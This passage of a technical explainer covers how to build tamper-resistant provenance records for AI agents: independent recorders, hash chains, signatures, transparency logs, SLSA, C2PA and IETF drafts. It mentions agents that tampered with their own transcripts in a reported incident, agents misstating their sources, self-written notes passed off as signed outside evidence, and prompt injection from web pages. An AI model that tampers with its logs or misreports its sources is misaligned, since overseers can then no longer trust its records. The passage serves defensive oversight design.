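A recorder can attribute an action to the wrong agent. In K-Dense BYOK, up to ten chats can share a folder at once, and if two actions finish close together, the application cannot determine which one changed a file. Wong and Chen argue that a false attribution can do more damage than recording the agent as unknown, because it blames one agent for another's action. ExecWeave therefore grades each finding by the weakest link it rests on. Links from system calls that the recorder traced directly to a process rank highest among the classified links, and guesses rank lowest.

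A company can use an uncertain link to set the label without blaming the agent. If the log is evidence, but not proof, that the agent's script opened C, the company should treat the report as confidential until someone confirms whether it did, but should not record that the agent concealed the contract.

The record can also show access correctly while the source's label is out of date. Suppose the company published the contract's terms last month but nobody changed the label on C. The rule will still block the report, even if the agent correctly states that the terms are public. The person responsible for the contract should then relabel C itself, which also fixes the problem for every later report.

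The access record cannot override some of the agent's statements about where data came from. If the agent says it took a price from P and not from C, the record shows only that it read both. To check the statement, the company would need to test which source influenced the price the agent gave.

### Keeping both accounts

The company should keep the agent's list even when it overrides that list to decide who may read the report. If it replaced {P, A} with {P, C, W}, nobody could later see that the agent had told readers it used an audit. Someone may have trusted the report because of that claim and would need to know.

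Disagreements can also reveal patterns across many runs. If an agent usually lists the contracts it reads, but rarely does so after visiting a particular website, someone should examine that website. If a recorder later turns out to have been faulty, the agent's list may be the only record of a source the recorder missed.

ExecWeave writes its guessed links to a separate file and leaves the original records unchanged. Similarly, K-Dense BYOK adds each correction to the agent's notebook as a new entry linked to the old one, which stays visible but struck through.

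### Using the agent's account to find support

The agent's account is often the quickest way to find the passage that backs a claim. Suppose an agent read 50 documents and only one of them supports a certain sentence. A reader who opens them in random order will need 25.5 documents on average. If the agent names a document and is right 70% of the time, the reader can start there and will need

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 26 = 8.5

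documents on average. The 26 consists of the wrong document and an average of 25 from the remaining 49.

Readers can use the observed record to find which sources to check. Wang and colleagues propose a "candidate" link for a source whose content may have reached a claim but which nobody has yet judged as supporting the claim or not. In the supplier report, C and W could be candidates even though the agent did not mention them. A reader who finds no support in P would know to check C and W next.

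The reader should accept the agent's suggestion only after opening the source, because Arslan's auditor often repeated wrong suggestions. Vispute and Kadam's example of their format shows what such a check can find. An agent investigates why clients cannot connect to a database and concludes that one server ran out of memory. It cites steps 2 to 4 as evidence and step 1 as grounds for rejecting two other explanations, including a network fault. Its stated reason is that all the servers were reachable.

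Step 1 does not support this reason. The agent had only looked up the database's network name and received three addresses, which does not show whether the servers at those addresses responded. Vispute and Kadam do not comment on the error, but a reader can find it by following the agent's pointer to step 1 and checking the tool output recorded there.

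## Who writes, signs and protects the record

An observed record should override an agent's declaration only if the agent could not have written or altered the record. If the agent can edit the log file, the log is little better than the agent's own list of sources. This is a practical risk, since the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with their transcripts.

### Conditions for an independent record

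A record is independent of the agent if three conditions hold:

1. The agent has no means of writing to it, whether through a tool, a script or the user account it runs under.
2. Every relevant access passes through the recorder.
3. The recorder is simpler than the agent and better protected.

The conditions go back to James Anderson's 1972 study for the US Air Force. It set out similar conditions for a reference monitor, the part of a system that checks each access to data. The third was that the monitor must be small enough to analyse and test thoroughly.

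*Warrant Certificate Authorities (WCA)* (Bondar, 2026) applies the idea to agents' tool calls but replaces the third condition with a requirement that anyone with the log and the right public keys be able to check every entry. This is useful, but a large and faulty recorder could still produce a log in which every entry passes the check.

Only part of the first condition is easy to meet. K-Dense BYOK gives its agent no tool that writes to the log, but this is enough only if the agent also cannot reach the log file from its command line. A safer design sends each entry to another machine as soon as the event happens. An agent that later takes over its own machine could stop new entries but not change those already sent.

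To meet the second condition, Bondar recommends letting the agent reach the network only through the recorder. The supplier agent would request web page W from the recorder, which would fetch it.

Even then, the company has to trust that the kernel reports file accesses correctly, as Agent-Warden assumes, and that the runtime logs everything it shows the model. The labels must also be right, since a perfect record of the agent opening contract C is of little use if someone has wrongly marked C as public. The operator (whoever runs the system) can usually switch off the recorder or edit its files, so keeping the agent away from the log doesn't stop the operator from hiding that a confidential contract went into a report.

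### The same principle in SLSA and C2PA

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard for recording how a software package was built. A developer submits code and build instructions to a build platform. The platform's control plane, which the developer does not control, starts the build and writes this record, called provenance. The build steps can run arbitrary commands, much like an agent, and the control plane corresponds to the recorder.

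The security company Encryption Consulting lists version 1.2, from November 2025, as the current stable release. It has three build levels above zero:

| Build level | Requirement for the provenance | Protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It exists, but may be incomplete and unsigned | Mistakes |
| 2 | A hosted platform generates and signs it | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | A hardened platform also keeps builds apart and the signing key out of their reach | Tampering during the build |

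From level 2, the provenance "MUST be generated by the control plane" and not by the developer. At level 3, the signing key "MUST NOT be accessible to the environment running the user-defined build steps".

As exceptions, the developer's build may supply the names and fingerprints of its own output files and, at level 2, the list of dependencies, which are the files the build fetched. Even at level 3, that list only has to be complete on a "best effort" basis. An agent's sources correspond to these dependencies, so a record with SLSA's strongest protection could still leave out contract C.

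SLSA also allows independent platforms to repeat a build and compare the results bit for bit. This works poorly for agents, which rarely write the same report twice, so protecting the original record matters more.

C2PA, the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, covers photos, video and other media. Its signed records consist of statements called assertions. In version 2, the software that assembles the record, called the claim generator, lists the assertions it created separately from those it gathered from elsewhere. For example, an image editor might create an assertion that it cropped a photo and gather a caption that the user typed. A record for the supplier report could similarly list P, C and W as sources the runtime logged and, separately, audit file A as a source the agent named. One signature could cover both lists.

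### What hashes, signatures, public logs and hardware prove

A hash function computes short codes like the file fingerprints in K-Dense BYOK's log. With a good one, nobody can find a second input that gives the same code. In a hash chain, the code for each log entry also depends on the code before it. Here is a toy version for the supplier run, with P = 3, C = 5 and W = 8:

new code = (7 × previous code + entry) mod 100.

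Starting from 0, the codes are 3, 26 and 90. If someone deletes C, the codes become 3 and 29, so anyone who kept the final code, 90, can tell the log has changed.

The chain does not stop anyone from changing the log. An operator could delete C, recompute the codes and present 29 as the original, unless someone else has a copy of 90. Cutting entries off the end also leaves a valid chain. Bondar lists hash chaining under "tamperproofness", but chaining only makes tampering detectable. The draft recommends, but does not require, sending the latest code to an outside log.

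A digital signature ties exact data to a secret key. If the runtime signs the statement "this log ends in 90", anyone with the matching public key can confirm that someone holding the secret key signed it, though the statement may still be false. If the agent signs a declared link such as "I used audit file A", the signature proves that the statement came from the holder of the agent's key, but not that the agent opened A.

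A transparency log is a public list, usually run by an outside organisation, that accepts new entries and never removes old ones. If the company submits the code 90 on Monday, it can't claim on Friday that Monday's code was 29. Such logs usually combine hashes in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until a single code remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. Proving that one entry is among a million takes about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. The proof does not show that the entry is accurate or that the company submitted all its runs. The log's operator could also show different versions to different people, so readers need to compare the codes they receive.

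With hardware attestation, a security chip hashes the software as the machine loads it and signs the result with a key that the software cannot extract. An auditor who has reviewed version 4 of a recorder can compare that version's hash with the signed one. If they match, the machine loaded version 4. The match does not rule out bugs in that version or an attack after the recorder started.

### Three proposals for agent records

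Three Internet-Drafts from 2026 propose formats for signed agent records. These are working documents that individuals submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, and none of them is a standard. An Internet-Draft is valid for at most six months, and the first versions of the two earlier drafts were due to expire on 29 August and 2 September 2026.

*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a signed file that records a whole conversation. Bondar proposes that data sources sign their responses to agents. *Binding Per-Action Authorization and Memory Provenance into Agent Action Capsules* (Rampalli, 2026) links a record of each action to the permission for it and the memory it was based on. The links are meant to work with SCITT, an IETF architecture for transparency logs.

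| Draft | What software outside the model can observe | What the agent could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Birkholz and colleagues | Times, tool calls, tool results, system events | The model's messages and reasoning |
| Bondar | Source's identity, response, time and signature | The query and the random number sent with it |
| Rampalli | Whether the action ran, and a hash of the response | The permission reference and the claim about memory, if the agent's own process writes the record |

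The first goal of Birkholz and colleagues is to assure that the recorded conversation is the one that took place. A signature alone can't assure this, because it protects the record only from the moment of signing. Their format has an optional field for the "tool or agent" that generated the record. Readers need this information because if the agent wrote the record, even the tool results in it are the agent's own report.

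In Bondar's design, a source with secret key *K* returns its response with

signature = Sign(*K*, H(query ‖ response ‖ time ‖ random number ‖ agent ID)),

where H is a hash function and ‖ joins the fields. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old response, and the agent ID prevents them from passing off a response to another agent. A company database that signs this way provides evidence of what it sent even if the runtime is faulty. The protocol rejects sources that have not registered a key, however, so the supplier agent could not read an ordinary web page such as W.

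A genuine signature can also make an agent's own work look like outside evidence. Suppose the supplier agent writes in the company database that the supplier is solvent, and later looks up the supplier there. The database returns the agent's note with a valid signature. Bondar searched a formal model of the system for such loops. The search found a loop in three steps when agents could write to sources, and no loops in 286 states when they could not. Bondar's remedies include giving agents read-only access and giving a note no weight when the agent that wrote it reads it back.

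Rampalli is the most explicit about these limits, with a section headed "Tamper-Evidence Is Not Honesty". In one field, whoever produced the record states that a sensitive decision used no quarantined memory entries, which are entries the system set aside because they did not come from the user's instructions. The draft treats this statement as a claim, which becomes evidence only when a verifier fetches the memory's own log and reaches the same result.

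### Whether existing recorders offer this protection

Wang and colleagues found no mention of signing, tamper-evidence or attestation in the descriptions of the observability and provenance systems they compared. Some systems may have protections that their descriptions omit. As described, the systems write to logs that the operator could edit, shorten or reorder. Such logs are adequate for debugging, when the people who produce them also read them, but not for an outside audit.

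*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder that does document such protection. After a run, the recorder hashes every evidence file. It can then sign the list of hashes, have an outside service timestamp it and add it to a Merkle log. Any later edit to a sealed evidence file makes verification fail. The October 2026 report therefore narrows the gap that Wang and colleagues found, although it comes from the recorder's developer and contains no new experiments.

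NovaFabric does not fully meet the three conditions for independence, though:

- The agent's program can write to the folder that holds the record. The seal covers the files as they are after the run, so it cannot reveal an ordinary edit the agent made before then. SLSA's level 3 bars build steps from altering the provenance in this way.
- If the recording code fails, the agent keeps working. NovaFabric counts the events it dropped, so a reader can see that something is missing but not what it was.
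- The software has about 260,000 lines of code, which is a lot to review even though only part of it does the recording.

Sealing is also optional. An exported bundle includes the key for checking its signature, so a forger could produce a new bundle with a new key, and it would pass the check. To rule this out, a reader has to compare the key with one obtained elsewhere. Before version 0.107, one of NovaFabric's two-person approval functions created a key for any new name, so one person could produce valid signatures as both proposer and approver.

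### The privacy cost of a complete log

A complete log contains a second copy of the sensitive data. The transcript of the supplier run includes the text of C and W, so under the join rule it is also confidential and untrusted. Colleagues who are not allowed to read the contract are not allowed to read the transcript either. An agent that analyses old transcripts could encounter hostile instructions from W.

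NovaFabric stores full prompts and responses at all four of its recording levels, including the one meant only for metadata. Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that this breaks the project's design rule. Before sealing the record, the software removes secrets that match known patterns, but those patterns miss passwords, some access tokens and most personal data.

Storing less makes the record harder to check. Wang and colleagues suggest that signing only the structure of a run (its steps, links and order) may be enough to detect deletions without revealing contents. Replacing file names with hashes would hide more, but names are often easy to guess. If a company numbers its contracts from 0001 to 9999, an outsider can hash all 9,999 names and see which match. Rampalli recommends adding a random value, called a salt, to the name before hashing it. If the salt stays secret, the outsider can't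 test guesses this way.

Keeping records can also conflict with requests to erase personal data. Birkholz and colleagues recommend keeping records for at least 12 months, and the EU AI Act requires at least six months for high-risk systems. If someone asks the company to erase their personal data during that time, deleting the entry breaks the hash chain.

One solution is to encrypt each person's data with a separate key before hashing it, and to destroy the key on request. Nobody can then read the data, but it stays in place in encrypted form, so the chain still verifies. NovaFabric has an experimental version, which keeps the key while a legal hold requires the company to preserve the records.
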